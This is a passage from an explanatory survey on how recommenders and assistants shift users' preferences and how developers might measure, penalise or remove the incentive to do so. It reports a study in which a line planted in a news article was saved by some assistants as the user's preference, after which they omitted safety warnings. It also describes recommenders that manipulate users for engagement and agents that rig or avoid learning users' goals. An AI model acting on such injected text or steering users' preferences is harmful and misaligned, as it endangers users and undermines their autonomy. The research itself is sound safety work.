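The lower bound is $(0.60-0.45)/0.60 = 25\%$. The upper bound is $0.55/0.60$, or about 92%, because 55% of the control group do not prefer A, so at most 55% of people can prefer it only because of exposure. Tian and Pearl prove that tightening these bounds requires further data or assumptions.

One such assumption is that exposure never turns anyone away from A, which makes the answer exactly 25%. This may be reasonable for a poison, since poisons rarely improve anyone's health, but it is doubtful for a recommender. Some people get tired of what a feed keeps showing them, and others react against it, as Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed readers would when shown articles from the opposing political side.

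The same calculation applies to Shi and colleagues' short experiments, where 70.1% of the AI group and 45.5% of the human group chose an AI for next time. Ignoring sampling error, between 35% and 78% of those who chose AI after talking to one would have chosen differently if they had talked to a person instead. The difference between the groups is strong evidence of an effect on the group, but because the range includes 50%, we can't tell whether any particular person's choice was more likely than not due to the conversation.

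US courts have faced a similar problem in cases about harmful products. According to Tian and Pearl, they have often required that exposure at least double the risk before holding a company responsible. The bounds support this as a cautious rule, because the lower bound exceeds 50% only when the outcome is more than twice as common among exposed people. A rise from 45% to 60% is well short of doubling.

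### Narrowing the range

Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, shows how to narrow the limits using other characteristics that researchers measured. Suppose half the people in the experiment are under 40. Among them, 90% of the exposed group and 60% of the control group prefer A, while among older people the figure is 30% in both groups. The overall figures are still 60% and 45%, but the upper limit for exposed supporters as a whole falls from 92% to 58%. The range is 33 to 44% for a younger supporter and 0 to 100% for an older one, because equal figures in the two older groups could mean that exposure affected nobody or that it persuaded as many people as it put off. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) similarly narrows the limits using partial knowledge of what causes what.

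A company can also combine its experiment with records of users who chose for themselves whether to have the feed. Suppose that 50 of every 100 users turn a personalised feed on, and 35 of those 50 prefer A. Of the 50 who leave it off, 15 prefer A. The experiment has shown that 45 of 100 would prefer A if nobody had the feed. Since 15 of those 45 are people who leave it off, the other 30 must be among those who turn it on. With the feed, 35 of them prefer A, so at least 5 of the 35, or 14%, prefer A because of the feed. Only 20 of the 50 would not have preferred A without the feed, so the maximum is 20 of 35, or 57%. Both limits are lower than before because people who turn the feed on were already more inclined towards A.

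The two sources together occasionally give a definite answer. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a patient who died after choosing to take a drug. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. These figures alone imply only that the probability that the drug was responsible is at least 12.5%. But outside the experiment, deaths among people who avoid the drug account for every death that would occur if nobody took it, so everyone who chose the drug and died would have lived without it. Tian and Pearl picked the figures to produce this result, and companies' own data is unlikely to be as conclusive.

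For most datasets, a developer can say roughly how much of a group's preference the system caused, but not which individual entries it caused. The rough estimate is enough to discount a group's total, such as a count of votes. Deleting or reducing particular people's preferences requires knowing which ones the system caused, and without that knowledge would penalise many people whose preferences the system did not affect. In the simplest case, where exposure turns nobody away from A, ignoring every exposed supporter of A would discard three unaffected preferences for each one that the system caused.

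### Keeping origin records in assistant memory

Many assistants save short notes about a user and apply them in later conversations, so they could record where each preference came from when they first save it. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested what happens when such notes contain preferences that the user never stated. The study, published in November 2026, covered five inexpensive models and 100 everyday decisions. In one condition, the user asked the assistant to summarise a news article that contained a line addressed to AI assistants. The assistant then wrote notes about the user and had them in memory when the user later asked about something unrelated.

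Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the planted line as the user's own preference every time, typically noting that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Their later answers left out at least one critical piece of information in 93% and 84% of cases, compared with 21% and 7% after the same article without the line. When a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, Gemini replied "Under an eave or awning" and did not mention carbon monoxide. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the instruction to omit warnings, so the problem is avoidable.

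Assistants also invented preferences without outside interference. A fifth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, noted a preference for brevity in 45% of the conversations with no planted line, apparently because the user had asked for a two-line summary. When users remarked in an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers, all five models usually saved this as a general trait. Cahyono did not show that the missing information harmed anyone, and commercial assistants may filter what they save.

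The records in these experiments were wrong, but nobody's preferences had shifted. A developer who knows that a note came from a web page can delete it without deciding how much shaped preferences should count, because the note is not the user's preference at all. But the assistants saved these notes without a source. Cahyono recommends that memory keep the origin of each entry, remain visible to the user and exclude preferences that come from outside content.

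Several designs already do some of this. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) separates what a system has seen about a user from what it has concluded, and shows the user the messages behind each conclusion. *QUMem* (2026) keeps each memory's place in time and a link to its source. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write each entry with four fields: the claim, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and whether it is still current. The system can then limit an order for oat milk to one delivery, or record that the user withdrew a liking for spicy food in message 61.

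On a test of personalised question answering, two assistants were 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points more accurate with these fields than with the same notes in plain text. The gain is small, so the stronger reason to keep such fields is that people can check them. The cited evidence may still be wrong, because Lu and colleagues did not check the factual content of the records they used for training.

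An evidence field also misses the influence that matters most for discounting. Suppose an assistant gives a man short answers for a year, and he then tells it that he prefers short answers. The record would correctly cite his message as the source but wouldn't show that the assistant may have taught him the preference. To capture that, a company would also have to log what the assistant did before he expressed the preference, and ideally vary answer length at random for some users. It could then compare those users to estimate how often short answers create a taste for short answers, though it would still have only a range of probabilities for this man.

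## Predicting a preference shift and penalising it in training

Even if a company cannot tell which of last year's ratings its recommender caused, it can try to stop the next recommender from shifting preferences. This requires predicting how a recommender would change people before they use it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to make this prediction from ordinary company logs and penalise the predicted shifts during training.

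### Inferring preferences that nobody observes

The method starts with records of what earlier recommenders offered each user and what the user picked. These records should come from several different recommenders, because a company that has only shown people popular videos has no data on how they respond to anything else.

Carroll and colleagues infer preferences from the recorded choices by assuming the usual exponential choice model, in which people are more likely to pick items they value more. They write a user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and the item she picks as another list, $x_t$. The dot product of the two, $x_t^\top u_t$, is the item's value to her, which they call engagement.

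A neural network then reads the user's history, $h_t$, and outputs probabilities for what her next preferences are. The developer cannot compare these with her real preferences, but can compare the choices they imply with the choices she made:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, h_t) = \sum_u P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\,P(u \mid h_t)$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the slate, the list of items on offer. Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that a woman prefers diving and a 30% chance that she prefers cooking. Under the choice model, a diving fan picks the diving clip on this slate 80% of the time and a cooking fan picks it 10% of the time. The predicted chance that she picks it is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 59\%$. If she picks it, training adjusts the network to give that choice a higher probability, for instance by raising its estimate of the chance that she prefers diving.

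The trained network can then simulate users' choices. The developer takes a user's history, lets a new recommender choose the next slate, draws a choice from the network's predicted probabilities, adds both to the history and repeats. Many such runs give a forecast of how preferences would shift under an unreleased recommender. Krueger and colleagues wrote the rules of preference change into their simulation by hand, whereas this method learns them from data.

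The penalty also requires an estimate of what the same user would prefer if she had used a different recommender from the start. One more network infers her preferences at the beginning of the records from her later choices, and another predicts from there how they would have developed under the other recommender. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts. They also go back only as far as the records do, so if she had already used the platform for years, her "initial" preferences may include earlier shifts.

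### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues chose some "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be especially problematic, and penalised departures from them instead of trying to define harmful shifts. They accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty will also fall on some harmless changes.

They use two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, which counts any shift as unsafe. They call this proposal very crude because people change anyway. The second is the natural preference shift, which would ideally be the change in someone who could see all the available content and was free to develop her own tastes. Since no such person exists, they approximate it with a recommender that shows random items.

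For either baseline, the distance from a safe shift is

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the recommender's policy, $u^\pi$ the preferences people develop under it and $x_t$ the items they pick under it. The distance is large if people value what they pick much more than they would have valued it with the safe preferences. Training subtracts both distances from engagement:

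$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi}\right] - \nu_1 D(u^{\pi}, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{rnd}})$$

$u_0$ stands for initial preferences, $u^{\text{rnd}}$ for preferences under the random recommender, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ for the strengths of the two penalties. Collecting the terms gives a simpler expression:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1\,x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2\,x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

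The penalised system therefore maximises a weighted average of three scores for the same items: one based on what a person wants now, one on an estimate of what she used to want, and one on an estimate of what she would have wanted with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three equally in their experiments. The penalty changes nothing if her preferences have not shifted, because the three scores are then the same. If they have shifted, the system discounts her current preferences, whatever they are.

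$D$ compares the value of the chosen items, not the preferences themselves, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Suppose a woman would value diving and cooking clips at 0.5 each under the safe baseline, but now values diving at 0.9 and cooking at 0.5. If the system shows her only cooking clips, $D$ is zero even though her taste for diving has grown. The penalty therefore discourages the system from benefiting from a shift more directly than it discourages the system from causing one.

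### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users so that they could check its estimates against the users' actual preferences. They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, trained the networks on 7,500 and kept 2,500 for checking. They represented each preference and each item as a direction on a circle. An item was worth 1 to a user if it pointed the same way as her preferences and -1 if it pointed the opposite way.

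All users' preferences started near 130°. Users tended to adopt preferences that they expected the coming feed to satisfy, and they expected that feed to look like an exaggerated version of the current one. They chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, and most consistently at 270°. Consistent users are easier to serve, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving people to 270°. With a random feed, they drifted towards 80° instead.

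The researchers compared systems that planned one step ahead with systems that planned over a long horizon. In this part of the experiment, the systems trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers calculated the scores from the simulation's own rules:

| System | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
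| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | -0.08 | -1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system had the highest engagement and moved people furthest from where they began. An item at 270° is worth 1 to someone whose preferences are there, but -0.77 to someone at 130° and -0.98 to someone at 80°. This is why the system scores well by current preferences and badly by the other two.

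With the penalty, people stayed much closer to both baselines, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company that earns money from engagement would probably disagree. The penalised system also had lower engagement than the unpenalised one that planned only one step ahead.

The penalised system's higher sum is weak evidence that it is better for users, because it was trained to maximise that sum, while the unpenalised systems were trained only on the first column. The result does show that the training worked and that a system could avoid the largest shifts while keeping much of its engagement. The simulation cannot show whether people are better off at 130° than at 270°, because the positions on the circle don't represent anything in particular.

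A real company would not know the rules by which its users change. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained long-horizon systems on the network's imitation of the simulated users. They then scored these systems twice, using the simulation's rules and using the network's estimates:

| System trained on the network's imitation users | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
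|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, actual score | 6.40 | -1.24 | -1.83 | 3.36 |
| No penalty, estimated score | 6.49 | -0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, actual score | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |
| Penalty, estimated score | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |

The penalty still worked, and the estimates ranked the two systems correctly. But the network made the unpenalised system look much safer than it was, estimating the gap between its scores by current and natural preferences at 5.01 when the actual gap was 8.23. For the penalised system, the estimate was too high by only about 0.3. The network was less accurate about the system that shifted preferences more, which is the one a company would most need to detect. This is probably because that system took users into situations that were rare in the training data.

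The experiment favoured the method in other ways. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting where a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting is like this. Half of the training histories came from a recommender that behaved much like the random one, which made the random baseline easier to predict. Users also had to pick something from every slate, whereas real people can close the app.

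### Setting a limit on influence

A penalised system can still shift preferences a long way if the gain in engagement is large enough. With equal weights, a change that scores +0.9 by current preferences and −0.4 by each of the two baselines raises the total by 0.1. Kanwal and Tran propose a limit instead, which they call bounded influence. A policy that exceeds the limit is inadmissible, however much engagement it would bring.

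They measure the gap at step $t$ between average preferences under the policy, $\pi$, and under a baseline policy, $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for preferences and $d$ for whatever measure of distance the developer picks. The policy must then satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for every } t$$

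$B$ is a budget for the whole period and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap at each step. Suppose 20% of people would choose a diving film under the baseline. A feed raises this share by 1 percentage point a week for ten weeks and then holds it at 30%. Over 52 weekly measurements, the gaps from the baseline add up to 475 percentage points. A second year at 30% would add another 520, although nobody's preferences moved during that year. A lasting shift of any size eventually uses up a fixed budget, so a developer would have to set $B$ for a stated period.

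Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap. With $\delta_{\max}$ at 10 points, the feed could move the share from 20% to 30% in the first week. To slow the change, a developer would also have to cap how much the gap grows each week.

Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If a feed moves left-wing users 10 points to the left and an equal number of right-wing users 10 points to the right, the audience's average does not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender pushed its users apart in this way. A developer can avoid the problem by calculating the gap for each group or user, though estimates for individuals are less reliable.

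Kanwal and Tran leave the budget, the cap, the distance measure and the baseline open, and have not tested the constraint. A company could find a lower limit for the cap by giving two random groups the same baseline feed. If the groups' measured preferences differ by 2 points through chance alone, a cap of 1 point would rule out recommenders that have no effect. The company could then train systems under several larger caps and publish how much each cap reduces engagement.

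The right baseline depends on what the system is for. In education, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline. If pupils with a good human tutor choose science books 15 points more often than before, and pupils with an AI tutor choose them 18 points more often, the gap is 3 points. Compared with no tutor, it would be 18. These comparisons help a developer pick a number, but somebody still has to judge how much influence is too much. Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should be stricter for systems that are persistent, personalised or very influential.

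The strictest limit allows no departure from how people would change without the system. Carroll and colleagues examined an objective with this limit in their later paper on changing reward functions. In most of their examples, the only policy that met it was to do nothing.

### When the choice model is wrong

Both the penalty and the limit depend on inferred preferences, so a wrong model of how people choose can lead the method to infer a shift that never happened or miss one that did. Carroll and colleagues tested this by giving their method wrong figures for how consistently people choose. The preference estimates stayed close to the best achievable when the error was moderate, but larger errors made them worse.

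They also found that the network predicted people's choices less accurately when the choice model was wrong, a warning sign that a real company could observe. The company could therefore try several choice models and keep the one that predicts best. This would not expose every mistake, because different preferences can imply exactly the same choices. For example, the company could still mistake the effect of an easier menu for stronger preferences and penalise the recommender for it.

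Some users also choose with the algorithm in mind. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants changed how they used likes and how long they spent on items to shape what they would see later. Almost half said they do this on real platforms. The researchers had told participants how the algorithm worked, which most platforms don't do, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

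Suppose a woman would click on 80% of diving clips if she clicked only for enjoyment, but she clicks on 40% because she doesn't want them to fill her feed. Under the exponential rule with $\beta = 1$, an 80% click rate means that she values clicking 1.39 units more than skipping, and a 40% rate means that she values it 0.41 units less. The developer would wrongly conclude that she mildly dislikes diving clips. The choice model might still predict her clicks well, so prediction errors may not reveal the problem. A better check would be to ask her to choose from a list that the recommender will not learn from.

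### A random feed is also an influence

In the simulation, the random feed moved people's preferences from 130° towards 80°. This shift counted as natural only because Carroll and colleagues had defined it that way. People who see random items learn what is common in the catalogue and may come to like it, so the baseline is skewed towards whatever the catalogue contains too much of.

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied how a random feed affects real people. For most of 2023, an Indian video and image platform similar to TikTok showed random posts to about 2 million users, while about 6 million kept the usual algorithm. Kalra analysed 231,814 active users who read Hindi. In the first month, those with the random feed spent 35% less time on the platform. They also searched more. Those who had previously seen the most toxic posts reported spending more time on other apps,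 so their random baseline partly reflects another company's algorithm.

The random feed reduced the number of toxic posts people saw by 27% on average. The number fell by about half, from 38 a month, among users who had been seeing the most, but rose from 10 to 13 among those who had been seeing the least. If seeing more toxic posts made this second group more tolerant of them, a penalty with a random baseline would treat the added tolerance as natural and push the recommender towards it.

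The old algorithm also had some influence on the feed. The platform's engineers replaced each person's preference numbers with random ones drawn from around the average user's. That average came from clicks on the ordinary feed, so any shift the algorithm had already caused across the whole audience could have carried over into the baseline.

After the experiment, Kalra found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups and could rule out differences as large as 5 percentage points. A penalty with a random baseline would have had little to correct in those attitudes. The survey did not measure tastes in posts, which are closer to what the penalty is meant to protect.

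A company can repeat the calculation with other baselines, such as a feed of the newest posts or one balanced across topics, to see how much the result depends on the baseline. It can do the same in an experiment that withholds personalisation.

### Welcome changes and frozen preferences

The penalty also applies to changes people welcome. Suppose a music service has taught a listener to love Schubert. She now values a Schubert song at 0.9, but she would have valued it at 0.2 when she joined and at 0.3 after a year of random music. A pop song is worth 0.5 to her by all three measures. Adding the three values with equal weights gives the Schubert song 1.4 and the pop song 1.5, so the service plays her the pop song. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) calls the reasoning behind the penalty promising but says "the execution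 is lacking", because only a person's meta-preferences can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones.

The initial baseline also penalises changes that come from outside the system, such as an interest in diving that a woman picked up from a friend. The natural baseline should not penalise this change, but the network's data cover only slates and choices, so the network may attribute her new interest to the recommender.

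Holding people to their starting preferences can do more harm when those preferences were bad for them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a man called Charlie while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. Because it is trained to satisfy those preferences, it keeps encouraging the patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because he may say he wants to stay as he is. Similarly, if the records begin after Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, using the initial baseline protects his new preferences rather than his earlier ones.

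The natural baseline allows people to change, but only as they would have without the system. A chatbot that helps someone overcome an addiction or a good tutor would cause a large departure from that baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

Unusually low rates of change would suggest that a penalty is freezing preferences. Suppose 30% of people without a personalised feed change their favourite kind of film over a year, measured outside the feed, but only 10% of those with the penalised recommender do. The recommender is then probably preventing changes that would otherwise happen. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2022 that a system that only minimised distance from initial preferences would act to keep people the same. They added engagement and the natural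 baseline to the objective partly to avoid that result.

### The missing test on real users

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a recommender with this penalty, or with Kanwal and Tran's limit, and tested it on real users. Experiments on Facebook, Reddit and X have compared feeds that promote or demote particular kinds of posts, but those feeds did not use a forecast of how people's preferences would change. Kalra's experiment included a random feed but no penalised system to compare it with.

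A platform could test the forecast before it tested the penalty. It would train the network on old records, use it to predict what people would choose from a fixed list after six months with a new recommender, and then give that recommender to a random group. If the network predicted that 30% would choose the diving film and 22% did, the platform would know that its forecasts were too inaccurate to use for a penalty of a few points. If the forecasts were accurate enough, it could randomly assign other users to recommenders with and without the penalty and compare their choices from the same list. It would also need to ask those users which changes they had wanted, since a smaller shift would not by itself show that they were better off.

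## Training on preferences the system did not shape

A penalised system still earns reward from what people want now, so a large enough rise in engagement can outweigh the penalty. Developers could instead train the system on a target that it gains nothing by changing.

Suppose a woman joins a video feed that shows her 100 clips a month. She clicks on 30% of cooking clips and 10% of diving clips, but a month of only diving clips would raise her click rate on them to 60%. Over two months, showing her only cooking clips would get 60 clicks and showing her only diving clips would get 70, so a system that earns a point per click does better by giving her a taste for diving. If the developer instead awards points for the clicks she would have made with the tastes she had when she joined, cooking clips still earn 60 points but diving clips earn only 20. The system can still change her tastes, but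 doing so earns it no extra points.

### Cutting the link from changed opinions to reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams of cause and effect to find out when a system can gain by changing a user. Its diagram of a content recommender has arrows from the posts the system chooses to the user's clicks, from the posts to her opinions, and from her opinions to her clicks. A system that maximises clicks can therefore choose posts that affect her clicks directly or posts that do so by changing her opinions.

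To test whether the system can gain from the route through her opinions, imagine that she sees the posts a best policy would choose, but holds the opinions that some other posts, $d$, would have given her. The system has an instrumental control incentive over her opinions if, under every best policy, this would change the expected number of clicks for some $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{O_d}\mid \text{observations}\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U\mid \text{observations}\right]$$

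Here $U$ is the number of clicks, $\pi^*$ is a best policy and $O_d$ is the opinions that posts $d$ would produce. For a system that makes a single decision, Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the opinions to the reward. If there is such a chain, whether the incentive arises depends on the numbers. The definition covers only influence that is a means to reward, so it leaves out side effects.

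The posts will influence the user's opinions whatever the developer does. But the developer can reward the system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. The chain of arrows then stops at her opinions. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that changing her opinions would no longer improve the system's performance.

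Her original opinions could be those she held when she joined, which the company can save and reuse. They could also be those she would hold today if she had never used the system, which is how *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* describes the proposal. If a friend introduced her to diving six months after she joined, the saved opinions would not include this interest, but the opinions she would hold without the system should. Nobody can observe those opinions, so the company would have to predict them, as it would for a penalty with a natural baseline.

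Updating the user model may restore the incentive. Suppose the company retrains the model on past clicks every month. January's posts change the woman's opinions, her changed opinions affect January's clicks, and those clicks train the model that scores February's posts. A chain of arrows again leads from posts through opinions to reward, but a diagram of February alone would not show it. A developer who relies on a diagram therefore has to include the data used to train the user model. The same applies to the first version of the model if its data come from people who were already using an earlier recommender.

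### Ignoring reward that comes through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this approach to systems that act over many steps. They divide what a system can affect into delicate and robust parts. Something is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Their main example is a user's preferences, because people may disagree about which preferences are better, and it may be unethical to build a ranking into a system. A user's loyalty to a news site could belong to the robust part, since a site may fairly try to win loyalty with good service.

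In a simplified version of their diagram, an action can earn later reward along two routes:

- action → loyalty → reward
- action → preferences → reward

A path-specific objective counts what the system earns along the loyalty route and ignores what it earns through preferences. It does this by calculating

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the total reward if the system takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ later, while the user's preferences, $Z$, develop as they would have after a default action, $\bar a$. Because $Z$ no longer depends on $a$, the system cannot raise its score by choosing an action that changes her preferences.

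A developer needs to estimate how a user's preferences would otherwise have developed. Farquhar and colleagues consider it most principled to simulate them under a trusted default policy. If that is impossible, the developer can use a rule for how preferences usually change, or hold them at their current value. Even a randomised experiment could not measure the path-specific reward over several steps. Later loyalty depends on both earlier loyalty and preferences, so the experiment would need a user whose loyalty responded to one action while her preferences responded to another. Developers can calculate the reward in a simulator, but elsewhere they have to approximate it or make further assumptions.

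All these estimates start from the preferences the user has when the system makes its decision, so a taste the system gave her last month counts in full this month. The objective removes a reason to shape preferences, but it does not discount those the system has already shaped.

### Two experiments with path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a small game where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushed the person in. The researchers treated the person's position as delicate, so the path-specific agent calculated its reward as if the person would keep blocking the short way. Pushing them therefore gained nothing, and the agent took the long way.

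They then made the agent act at random 10% of the time. When it accidentally knocked the person into the river, it took the short way afterwards because the person was already in the water. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. It is less appealing when the delicate thing is a preference. If such a recommender accidentally turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, it would then have a reason to keep showing him conspiracy videos, because he would now like them.

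The second experiment used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where users become more interested in whatever they see. It again used population-based training, which can reward recommenders for making users more predictable, but it changed the scoring. The new scoring measured each recommender's success as if users' interests had stayed at their starting values, developed under a random recommender, or followed a simple rule in which each favourite topic becomes slightly more popular.

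Across 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary scoring, and the version with the random recommender did slightly better than the other two. The recommenders stayed about as accurate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Users' loyalty changed as fast as under ordinary scoring, as the researchers intended, because they had not treated loyalty as delicate.

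Users' interests still drifted. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because users came to like whatever it showed them. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they showed each user the same topics more often. Krueger and colleagues' remedy of moving recommenders between groups of users slowed the drift at first. But it also made the recommenders more accurate, which eventually increased the drift, so removing the incentive did not make the environment safe. In the same way, a feed that shows diving clips to a woman only because she already likes them a little may turn her mild interest into a passion.

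Farquhar and colleagues call something stable if actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. A single example can show that an environment is unstable, but stability is hard to prove. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. The experiment on X supports this only in part, since turning the algorithm on changed people's views on current issues but did not significantly change their party allegiance.

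Like the penalty, path-specific objectives make no allowance for changes that people welcome. With such an objective, a music service would have no reason to teach a listener to love Schubert. *Solutions to preference manipulation* makes this criticism of both path-specific objectives and Everitt and colleagues' user model, and concludes that "causal analysis alone won't cut it". A causal diagram can show that a system changed a preference, but not whether the person wanted the change.

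### Learning what someone wants without steering the answer

An assistant often has to learn what a user wants while it is already serving her. If it can affect what it learns, it may steer her towards goals that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who will aim to become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which to choose and adopts the answer as a goal. Success is worth 10 points to a would-be banker but only 1 to a would-be doctor, because banking is easier. What the child can do depends on how the parents will answer:

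| What the child knows in advance | Goal after asking the mother | Goal after asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |
| Each parent has an even chance of giving either answer, independently of the other | Even chance of each | Even chance of each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, with an even chance of either answer | Even chance of each | Even chance of each | Uninfluenceable |

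A process is unriggable if the learner's behaviour cannot change the reward function it will end up with on average. Write $h_m$ for what has happened so far, $h_n$ for a complete history and $e(h_n)$ for the average reward function that the process assigns after that history. Then

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi)\, e(h_n)$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. When the child knows that the parents disagree and how, the average depends entirely on whom the child asks. The child is then choosing a goal and not learning one.

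Being uninfluenceable is a stricter condition. The facts about the world must settle the right goal, or at least its probability, so that the learner's actions only provide evidence about those facts:

$$P(R \mid h_n) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_n)$$

$R$ is a reward function and $\mu$ is a possible state of the world. If the parents agree, asking either one reveals the same fact. If they answer independently, they may disagree. The child's choice of parent then decides the goal, although the child could not have known which goal that choice would produce.

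Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show why making a process unriggable is not enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and it normally wants its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

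A riggable process can also make an agent avoid learning. In one of their experiments, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and each move subtracted 0.1 points. Until the agent asked, it gave the two goals equal weight, so it expected 4.9 points from going straight to the banker's money. It could have earned at most 0.7 after asking, so it learned not to ask. It scored -0.1 on the doctor's goal, while an agent whose goal did not depend on asking scored 0.9. An assistant with the same fault might avoid asking a user whether she still wants daily reminders if it expected her to say no.

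Armstrong and colleagues show that developers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. If developers tell an agent to pursue whatever goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write an easy goal itself. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal that someone would have written had they never switched it on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope. Scoring a recommender by the opinions a user would have had without it applies the same idea.

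The method requires developers to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is a problem for assistants, because users need to be able to correct them, and an assistant can influence the corrections. The method also assumes that people have preferences that exist without the system's influence. A woman who has never thought about cave diving may have no preference about it until the feed shows her some. In that case, the system cannot work out how much she would enjoy the clips from any fact about her life without the feed.

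### How serving initial preferences can push someone away from them

Training a system on preferences it cannot influence may still lead it to change the person. Carroll and colleagues (2024) adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would hate it and score each step of that life at -10.

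Suppose that Derek as he is now would score each step as a poet at +10, that he would score it at -10 once he became one, and that both versions of him would score his present life at 0. Over ten steps of writing poetry, the present Derek's scores add up to 100 and the poet's to -100. An assistant rewarded according to his initial preferences gets the 100, so it encourages him to become a poet and remain one. It gains nothing from the change in his preferences, which happens only because he is living the life he had wanted.

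Everitt and colleagues' user model would not protect Derek, because it would contain his original ambition. Using the preferences he would have had without the assistant would not help either, because he would still have dreamed of being a poet. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, his preferences are unstable, and the assistant changes them as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Derek accepted in advance that poetry might make him unhappy, and people sometimes have good reasons to put an achievement before happiness. One could defend the assistant on those grounds, but once Derek is a poet, he no longer wants the achievement either. The assistant would be making him miserable for an ambition he has lost. Carroll and colleagues judge this outcome undesirable, though they acknowledge that such judgements are normative and that readers may disagree.

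### Eight choices of whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in which version of a person scores the system's actions. The table shows what the best policy does under each objective for Bob before he has seen any conspiracy videos, for Derek before he becomes a poet, and for Diana, who is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. The table assumes interactions of several steps.

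| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step, for that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Final | The person at the end, for every step | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step | Nudges her |
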